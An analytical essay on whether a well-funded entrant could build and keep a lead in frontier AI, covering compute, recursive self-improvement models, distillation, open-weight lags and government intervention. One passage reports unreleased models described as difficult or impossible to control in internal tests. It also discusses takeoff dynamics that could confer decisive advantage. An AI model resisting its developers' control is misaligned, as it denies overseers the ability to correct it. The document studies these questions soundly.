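| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat Meta's Muse Wonder by 11 points for less than a fifth of the price. Meta's cheaper model, Muse Ember, did better. It matched Claude Haiku 5.5 for a third of the cost, which makes it a useful product but doesn't give Meta a lead at the frontier.

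### Google started in front

Google had a research lead before most of its rivals existed, and Phil Goetz declared it the winner as early as 2013. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, was using AI chips of its own design by 2015, and produced AlphaGo and then the transformer over the next two years. It was better placed than any other company to jump ahead in language models over the next five years.

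Google's researchers also built chatbots, and the company described one, LaMDA, in 2021. But it was slow to offer them to the public because it worried about false or offensive answers appearing under its name and had a very profitable search business to protect. The far smaller OpenAI used Google's published design and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Despite its resources, Google also failed to keep its most valuable knowledge inside the company. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left. One of them, Noam Shazeer, left in 2021 to start Character.AI, which offered chatbots with invented personalities. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues.

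Google released Gemini Ultra about 14 months after ChatGPT came out. It roughly matched GPT-4, which was by then nearly a year old. Google took first place 28 months after ChatGPT, with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Gemini 3 led again that November, and competitors again caught up quickly. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the best score on one of the index's nine tests, on automating office work, but was eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5 overall.

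Google's record is strong evidence that having the best researchers and the most hardware doesn't guarantee a lead. It is weaker evidence about what a determined and secretive owner could do, because Google gave away the transformer, when keeping it secret might have put the company nearly two years ahead. Google also earns money from its competitors, having invested in Anthropic and supplied Safe Superintelligence with most of its computing power until 2026.

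### A laboratory that sells nothing

Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is closer than DeepSeek to the small, secretive group described in the insight argument. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, started it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It has no product or revenue, and says its only goal is to build a safe superintelligence. About 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026).

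Investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024, at a $5 billion valuation, and a reported $2 billion the following March. By July 2026 it had raised $7 billion in total, which is more than $200 million for each person on the LinkedIn list but still not much compared with the largest developers' budgets.

卜 reports in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓* that Sutskever describes SSI's research as focused on neglected aspects of how the human brain works. This sounds a little like Steven Byrnes's idea that language models lack something brains have, but SSI has published almost nothing, so outsiders can't tell how similar the two ideas are.

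In July 2026 Nvidia made what SSI called a substantial investment in the company, reportedly $5 billion. The deal would let SSI increase its compute tenfold in 12 months, and SSI announced that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Levy's explanation was that deep learning happens when a small, talented team has a big computer.

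Robin Hanson asked what could persuade investors to fund a secret plan to get ahead of everyone. In SSI's case, Sutskever's reputation was enough for the early rounds, and Nvidia decided to invest after a rare look at the research. Nvidia's decision is only modest evidence that the research is good, because Nvidia sells chips. Some of its money will probably come back as sales, and it also gets a famous customer that used to depend on Google's chips.

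Training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase in a year would gain SSI only a factor of two on developers growing at that rate. Unless it had much better methods, a laboratory with a fiftieth of a leader's compute would need nearly six such years to catch up. Richer companies can also hire away SSI's staff. Gross left in June 2025 and joined Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy SSI.

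Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that SSI might soon show its first product. The company was more than two years old, and nobody outside it could say whether it was far behind the frontier, near it or ahead.

### More money didn't make entry much faster

| Entrant | Money | Compute | Time to near the frontier | Longest lead since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
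| DeepSeek | $185 million for High-Flyer's clusters | about 10,000 A100s, and 2,048 H800s for V3 | 20 months from founding | none |
| xAI | $12 billion raised in 2024 | 100,000 H100s, then 200,000 | 19 months from its announcement | weeks |
| Meta, after June 2025 | $14.3 billion for the Scale AI stake, plus capital spending | 600,000 H100 equivalents in early 2025 | 15 months | none |
| Google, after ChatGPT | $195–205 billion of capital spending in 2026 | its own chips, total undisclosed | 14 months | weeks to months |
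| SSI | $7 billion before Nvidia's investment | undisclosed | unknown after two years | unknown |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable, since some cover only hardware and others cover whole companies. But xAI raised about 65 times what High-Flyer had paid for its clusters, and the two took almost the same time to get near the frontier. Meta and Google, which already had large AI teams and data centres, were a few months quicker. The time may depend mostly on how long a team needs to learn and test the known methods. High-Flyer's staff had been learning to run big clusters since 2019, which partly made up for having less money.

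All four entrants also used methods that others had already shown to work. DeepSeek trained a reasoning model after OpenAI had demonstrated one, and xAI built a larger cluster after others had shown that larger clusters helped. Their entry times are therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to find a method nobody has demonstrated.

### Missing failures and secret successes

With SSI's result unknown, there are only four completed attempts. If each had a 20% chance of producing a jump, the chance of seeing none would still be 41%. Four failures would be surprising by the usual 5% standard only if the chance per attempt were above about 53%. This calculation also treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't, because two companies can't both be years ahead of everyone else. The cases are evidence against the idea that a fortune nearly always buys a large lead, but they are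 too few to distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% one.

The entry times are probably too optimistic, because people write about the entrants that succeed. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff. Other rich entrants may have given up before anyone heard of them, such as quant funds that bought chips, trained a mediocre model and went back to trading. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many tried.

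Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. A company could be well ahead in private while its products looked ordinary, and a group that sold nothing wouldn't appear at all. High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s for about two years before it founded DeepSeek, and even people who knew Liang thought the plan was a hobby. Most of the world noticed only because DeepSeek released its work.

If someone secretly succeeded in building advanced AI on ten chips, as Byrnes imagines, there would be almost no other trace of it until the owner used it. It might then be hard to miss, since even Renaissance couldn't hide that it was making extraordinary amounts of money.

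## Whether AI that does research would widen a lead

None of the rich entrants has yet extended a lead of a few weeks or months into a longer one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes the remark and examines what might prevent this.

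Amodei is describing the software feedback loop, in which AI systems find better ways to design and train AI. These improvements make the systems better researchers, or let the same chips run more of them, and the systems then improve the software again. The loop could be very fast because it doesn't require building new chip factories. But the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find.

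Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half, and progress keeps slowing. If instead the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would in theory fit into the first eight months.

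### Shulman's model

Carl Shulman described this loop for emulations, or computer copies of human brains, in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In his model, the loop starts when a project can run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would pay to hire somebody. From then on, the project's research depends on how much hardware it has rather than how many experts it can find. A few thousand people were still making good progress at that point, so Shulman expected millions of copies to make much more, even with diminishing returns.

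His model has three quantities:

- s, the stock of knowledge, counted as the researcher-years that the project has spent on improving its emulations
- h, the amount of hardware
- e, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The hardware runs h × e researchers, and each of them adds one researcher-year a year, so:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Shulman didn't specify how e depends on s. A simple choice is e = k × s^a, where k is a constant and a measures how much knowledge helps. Each doubling of s then multiplies the number of researchers by 2^a. If s₀ is the knowledge at the start, there are three cases:

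- **a below 1:** s^(1−a) = s₀^(1−a) + (1−a) × h × k × t. Growth is slower than exponential. At a = 0.5, for example, knowledge eventually grows with the square of time.
- **a equal to 1:** s = s₀ × exp(h × k × t). Growth is exponential, and knowledge doubles every ln 2 / (h × k) years.
- **a above 1:** growth runs away. The formula gives infinite knowledge after 1 / ((a−1) × h × k × s₀^(a−1)) years, so in practice some physical limit would have to stop it before then.

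Suppose a project starts with 1,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 1,000 emulations:

| a | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | Emulations after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | 1,750 |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 4,500 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 months | 5.0 months | 3.5 months | 64,000 |

A richer project can buy more hardware, which raises h. At a = 1, a project with ten times the hardware doubles its knowledge ten times as fast, every 25 days instead of every 8.3 months. After a year, the poorer project's knowledge has grown 2.7-fold and the richer one's 22,000-fold.

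Shulman wrote that steady doubling needs a different function e for each amount of hardware, and that ten times more hardware would then cause "an immediate explosion". In the version above, knowledge doubles every year only if a = 1 and k = ln 2 / h, so k must differ for each h. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times faster but doesn't change which of the three cases applies, so at a = 0.5 the richer project still slows down.

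The model also assumes that a thousand researchers working at once do a thousand times as much as one, but they would sometimes duplicate each other's work. If output rose only with the square root of their number, ten times the hardware would make research 3.2 times as fast. No private actor has close to ten times the hardware of its richest rivals.

### What happens to a six-month head start

Now suppose two projects have the same hardware and start from the same point, but the second starts six months later. The second follows exactly the same path, so it is always six months behind. What changes is how much those six months are worth. The table shows how many researchers the leader can run for each one that the follower can run:

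| Months since the leader started | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 3.4 |
| 18 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 8 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 343 |

Automating research therefore doesn't widen a lead by itself. The ratio grows only if a is above 1, and most of the growth comes right at the end. Even then, if the leader reaches a physical limit, the follower reaches it six months later and the gap closes. The leader would have an enormous advantage for a few months, and could keep it only by using it to, for example, buy up hardware or stop the follower.

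*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a second feedback loop, in which better AI could bring a company more revenue to pay for more chips and data. The paper warns that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to very large differences in power.

### Hanson's objection

According to Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate, Robin Hanson replied to Shulman that the model contained "a basic economic confusion". A firm that can make emulations for less than they sell for will profit. But anyone with money can pay for research, and being good at making emulations doesn't necessarily make a firm good at finding cheaper ways to make them.

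Yudkowsky answered that the firm would use its emulations as researchers, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. The firm would get its emulations "wholesale instead of retail", and its advantage would compound. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. A firm that uses its own product gives up the money it could have made by selling or renting it to others.

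Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20 an hour to run and rents for $100. A firm that uses the engineer in its own laboratory gives up $100 of rent, the same amount a rival would pay for that hour. Owning the engineer makes the firm richer, but it doesn't make the firm's research cheaper than anyone else's. Hanson added that if buying from yourself were such a big advantage, firms would join large cooperatives to do it. In fact, conglomerates are usually more efficient after a breakup.

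Shulman answered that the firm wouldn't rent its emulations out. Only the firm would know the design, and its ownership rights would not be secure, so selling might mean losing the secret. Competition would then drive down its profits. If the firm improved the emulations before selling them, its secret could become worth far more. Meanwhile, rivals would have to hire people, who cost more and learn more slowly.

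Hanson is right if rivals can rent the same researchers at the market price; otherwise, Shulman is. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their code private and sell services. AI companies now do the same, which helps them protect their secrets but also lets competitors rent the product. Serving customers also takes chips away from research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought this was worth more than the other research it could have done with those chips.

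### Is the exponent above 1?

Much of the recent work on the loop builds on Shulman's. Tom Davidson thanks Shulman in his *Takeoff speeds report* for introducing many of the core ideas, and later wrote the Forethought report with Daniel Eth. Their main variable, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. It is the same as *a* in the version of Shulman's model above.

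Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28% a year in the typical case while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, so r is roughly 4. Forethought takes the other figures from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
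| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

These figures mostly leave out new abilities and improvements made after training, so Forethought raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past improvements while their supply of computing power was growing, and that growth may account for some of the progress.

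That range covers all three of Shulman's cases, so it doesn't settle whether a lead would widen. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) also get estimates on both sides of 1, and they think the data behind them are poor. A reader of a follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from guesses by five AI company employees.

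Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that r is incomplete because Shulman's model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates how many AI researchers a company's chips can run from the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only the first improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only the second improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks. Runaway growth requires returns to research above 1 on both measures.

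Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Runaway growth occurs in 49% of his simulations. That share is probably too high, because the model omits the chips that researchers need for experiments and training.

An exponent of 1.07 would also add little to a leader's advantage. In the example with the six-month head start, the leader would go from about 1.7 researchers for each of the follower's to about 1.8 over the same 17 months. A small lead becomes overwhelming within a couple of years only if the exponent is well above 1. Tadepalli's range includes such values, but his central estimate is lower.

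### Experiments need chips

AI that does research can produce many ideas, but testing them still takes chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers and chips can replace each other, known as the elasticity of substitution, using data on pay, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity is high if companies switch heavily to chips when chips get cheaper. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops them.

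The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop the loop. The second version counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, and these experiments get more expensive every year. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. At zero, a company that added researchers without adding large experiments would gain nothing.

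The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year. The exact ratio doesn't matter, but both results could be wrong if it changed over time.

The disagreement depends largely on how big a useful experiment has to be. Forethought argues that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't happen, because experiments have to be close in size to the most powerful model a company can train. If better software lets the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, the experiments grow too and use as much hardware as before. Forethought replies that small experiments can often stand in for large ones, since OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's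 properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But the two biggest algorithmic gains of the past decade were much larger at scale than anyone would have predicted from small tests, so some large experiments are probably unavoidable.

The loop also can't repeat within days if each new generation of AI needs months of training. Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. The time needed for training would delay a runaway loop but not necessarily prevent it.

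*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that progress might come in spurts. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the run would still cost half as much as before. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall until somebody improved the other process.

### What AI companies have measured

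The same paper estimates how strong the loop already is, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It calculates that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. Staff said AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. The economists think even fourfold was too high, but they also think the return on each point is rising.

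The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this overstates the real gain. It also describes a regular test in which a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People still choose most of the research directions.

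*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's attempt to measure how much faster the models themselves are improving, which the evidence above doesn't show. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

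Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI speeds up research but doesn't supply more chips, so doubling the overall pace takes much more than twice the research work. By a rough calculation, AI would have to do the work of a staff about five times as large to double the pace, if better methods account for 55% of progress and Ryan Greenblatt's formula for research labour and compute is right. Anthropic's employees reported a figure close to this.

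In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. She notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

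But a faster pace doesn't prove that the loop keeps speeding research up. AI could double the speed of research once, and progress could then hold steady at the new speed. Some of the change also has another explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR likewise thought that other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025.

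METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic may have sped up more than its rivals, which could be an early sign of a widening lead, or part of its doubling may be noise.

### What a rich outsider could rent

If AI companies sell their best models, a rich outsider can buy research labor without recruiting people from Google. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, and their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

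At that price, 1,000 agents working around the clock would cost about $200 million a year. Medallion's average trading profit would pay for that 15 times over. But anyone else with $200 million could rent the same agents, so they would help a newcomer catch up but not get ahead. They would help most if the newcomer had an unusual idea and needed a large staff to develop it. The newcomer would also need chips for its experiments, and if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, the agents would be of little use without them. Its secret idea would also pass through a competitor's computers, unless it used a weaker open-weight model on its own machines.

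If the companies keep their best models to themselves, the outsider falls behind. Suppose a leader's progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. A rival that gets everything except the AI assistance moves at 1.2 times the old pace and falls another eight months behind every year. If it can rent older models that give it half the benefit, it moves at 1.6 times the old pace and falls behind by three months a year.

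AI companies already hold back some of their strongest models for a time, but they also need revenue to pay for chips. They usually sell because, by Hanson's argument, keeping a model means forgoing what customers would have paid for it. A company that thought the exponent was well above 1 would have a much better reason to forgo that revenue, because a few months of exclusive use might be worth more than the lost sales. An outsider who depended on rented researchers would then lose access to them just as the loop became strong enough to determine who was ahead.

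## How long a lead would last

Even if a company kept its best model to itself, a large lead would most likely end because rivals worked out how to build a similar model or because the company's government intervened. Events in 2026 give some idea of how quickly each can happen.

### How rivals learn a method

Rivals can catch up by reading published papers, hiring people who know the leader's methods, stealing those methods, or training their own models on answers from the leader's model. A developer can stop publishing, but showing that something works still helps rivals, because they then know it is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several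 developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some of them with several times less compute.

Copying still takes time, because even a rival that understood a new method on the day it appeared might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own system. Rivals also seem to get only incomplete information. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get full instructions from others.

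The richest firms both gain and lose knowledge when people change jobs, but they can offer higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A rich company can therefore hope to learn more from the people it hires than it loses when others leave.

A small group can usually keep a secret longer because fewer people can give it away. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 2% chance a year of taking it to a rival. The first leak then comes after 20 months on average if 30 people know it, but after two months if 300 do. If rivals would also take two years on average to find the method by themselves, the 30-person group's average lead falls to 11 months, while the 300-person group's hardly changes. The 2% is invented, and Renaissance must have done far better, since it stayed ahead for decades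 with a staff that grew to about 300. AI researchers may be harder to keep, as the transformer's inventors showed by leaving Google.

Theft is the main threat to the lead of a group that publishes nothing and sells nothing. A thief who copies the group's trained model catches up immediately if they have enough chips to run it. But the model doesn't come with the knowledge needed to train the next one, so the group can pull ahead again. A thief who steals the training method still has to do the training, but can then keep improving the result.

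### Training on the leader's answers

The word "distillation" comes from a 2015 technique in which one model learns to match the probabilities that another gives to each possible output. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word more loosely. In this looser sense, a developer typically pays for access to a stronger model and trains its own model to predict the stronger model's answers.

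AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes several cases in which developers used US models to train Chinese ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies that are short of chips because they pay for the answer to a hard question once and can reuse it as often as they like.

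Epoch AI thinks distillation can make a developer's compute go several times further, though the evidence is patchy. Much depends on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. After training on R1's answers, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. A model usually also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well on many kinds of task.

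At 20-fold growth a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is nine months behind. If distillation made its compute five times as effective, the rival would have the equivalent of half the leader's compute and be less than three months behind. Distillation can therefore remove much of a lead that comes from hardware. It is less useful for overtaking, because the follower depends on someone else to produce better answers first.

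### How much distillation explains

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, concealed themselves by using resellers known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

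Distillation isn't illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors. AsiaOne reports that US officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

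The agencies say DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the output of American models, including GPT-5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it can't explain why the original R1 was good enough to shake the stock market. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, and the agencies may mean those versions.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a harder case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. But Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives figures that date Fable 5's first release to June 9, about five weeks before K3's launch. That is still too short to train a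 frontier model from nothing, but it may be long enough to add a final stage of training on another model's answers. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens.

Fable 5 probably wasn't responsible for most of K3's ability, though. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the best proprietary model when Moonshot released its parameters. If the release came at the end of July, as planned, K3 had only reached the level of a model from late April.

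The accusation that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale is believable, especially as Chinese researchers describe doing it in their own papers. The agencies offer much less support for calling distillation the core of those companies' work, because they don't estimate how good the companies' models would have been without it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from frontier models is a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese developers wouldn't suffer massively if they lost access to it. If distillation is worth a factor of five, losing it would put them about six months further behind, which would matter to an American company but would not put it years ahead.

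### How far behind the copiers are

Open-weight models give the best public measure of how quickly others catch up, because anyone can download and test them. For each one, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

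Several other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a combined score on which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier GLM model on short tasks and on simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model's lag at four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the attacks.

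| Ability measured | When | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General | average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

If effective compute grows 20-fold a year, a three-month lag means about a twofold difference in effective compute, and a lag of six and a half months means about a fivefold difference. AISI had measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025. Its figures and Epoch AI's come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag has grown since the middle of 2026.

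In AISI's tests, the best open-weight model in June 2026 was only as good as Claude models released between November and February. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. The tests don't support the conclusion, which some writers drew from the progress of open-weight models, that a leader couldn't keep a dangerous ability to itself at all. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), for example, suggested in June that there was no longer much point in arguing about restricting Anthropic's Mythos.

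Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, K3 rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. But a model can rival the leaders on popular benchmarks and still be well behind in hacking. Epoch AI's October measurement falls within Amodei's range.

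### Why the true lead may be longer

A lag like Raschka's measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two can differ a lot. If followers improve half as fast as the leader did, a three-month lag means they will need six months to catch up to where the leader is now.

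Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

A firm's lead could be much larger than its released models show. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier, in private. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on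 about 9% of them, which anyone judging OpenAI only by its products would have missed.

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. According to the article, an Anthropic mathematician used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and employees are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the companies permanently.

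Suppose a company uses a model privately for four months before selling it, and copiers match it three months after that. The public lag is three months, but the company's actual lead was seven. If it never sells the model, rivals can't distil it and outsiders can't measure the lead. Rivals may also have unreleased models. Artificial Analysis had tested Kimi K3.1 Pro before Moonshot released its parameters, so a lag based on that release date slightly overstates how far behind Moonshot was.

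Unreleased models are also weak evidence that one company is far ahead of the next, because OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed startling results from such models within about two months of each other. These results do show that the leading companies as a group are further ahead of everyone else than public scores suggest. That makes it harder for a private fund to catch up by buying access to other companies' products.

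### What governments did in 2026

Carl Shulman claims that a government would seize cheap emulations from a private firm. Officials would first have to learn that the technology exists, and then be willing to take it. The firm would lose its lead, but the state might gain it.

American policy in 2026 was milder than Shulman expected, though much less permissive than it had been. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly didn't require a licence. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it couldn't restore until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing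 System* (2026) describes all this as licensing in practice.

Fable 5 was apparently one of the two models. If so, officials acted three days after its release, so a government can move very quickly against a publicly visible product. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales but kept its models, chips and staff. If rivals' effective compute grows 20-fold a year, it would grow by about 17% in 19 days. A sales ban doesn't necessarily stop a model's owner from using it for research, and while the ban lasts, it is harder for rivals to distill the model.

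The episode makes Shulman's claim more plausible, but it isn't a direct test, because neither model gave Anthropic a decisive strategic advantage. Officials who intervene over a model that rivals can match within months would have a far stronger reason to intervene over one that nobody could match. They might still prefer controlling the company to owning it, since its researchers could leave if the state took it over.

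Governments can also lengthen a lead. The day before Reuters published its investigation, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A government may help a company it regards as a national asset against foreign rivals, probably in exchange for more supervision.

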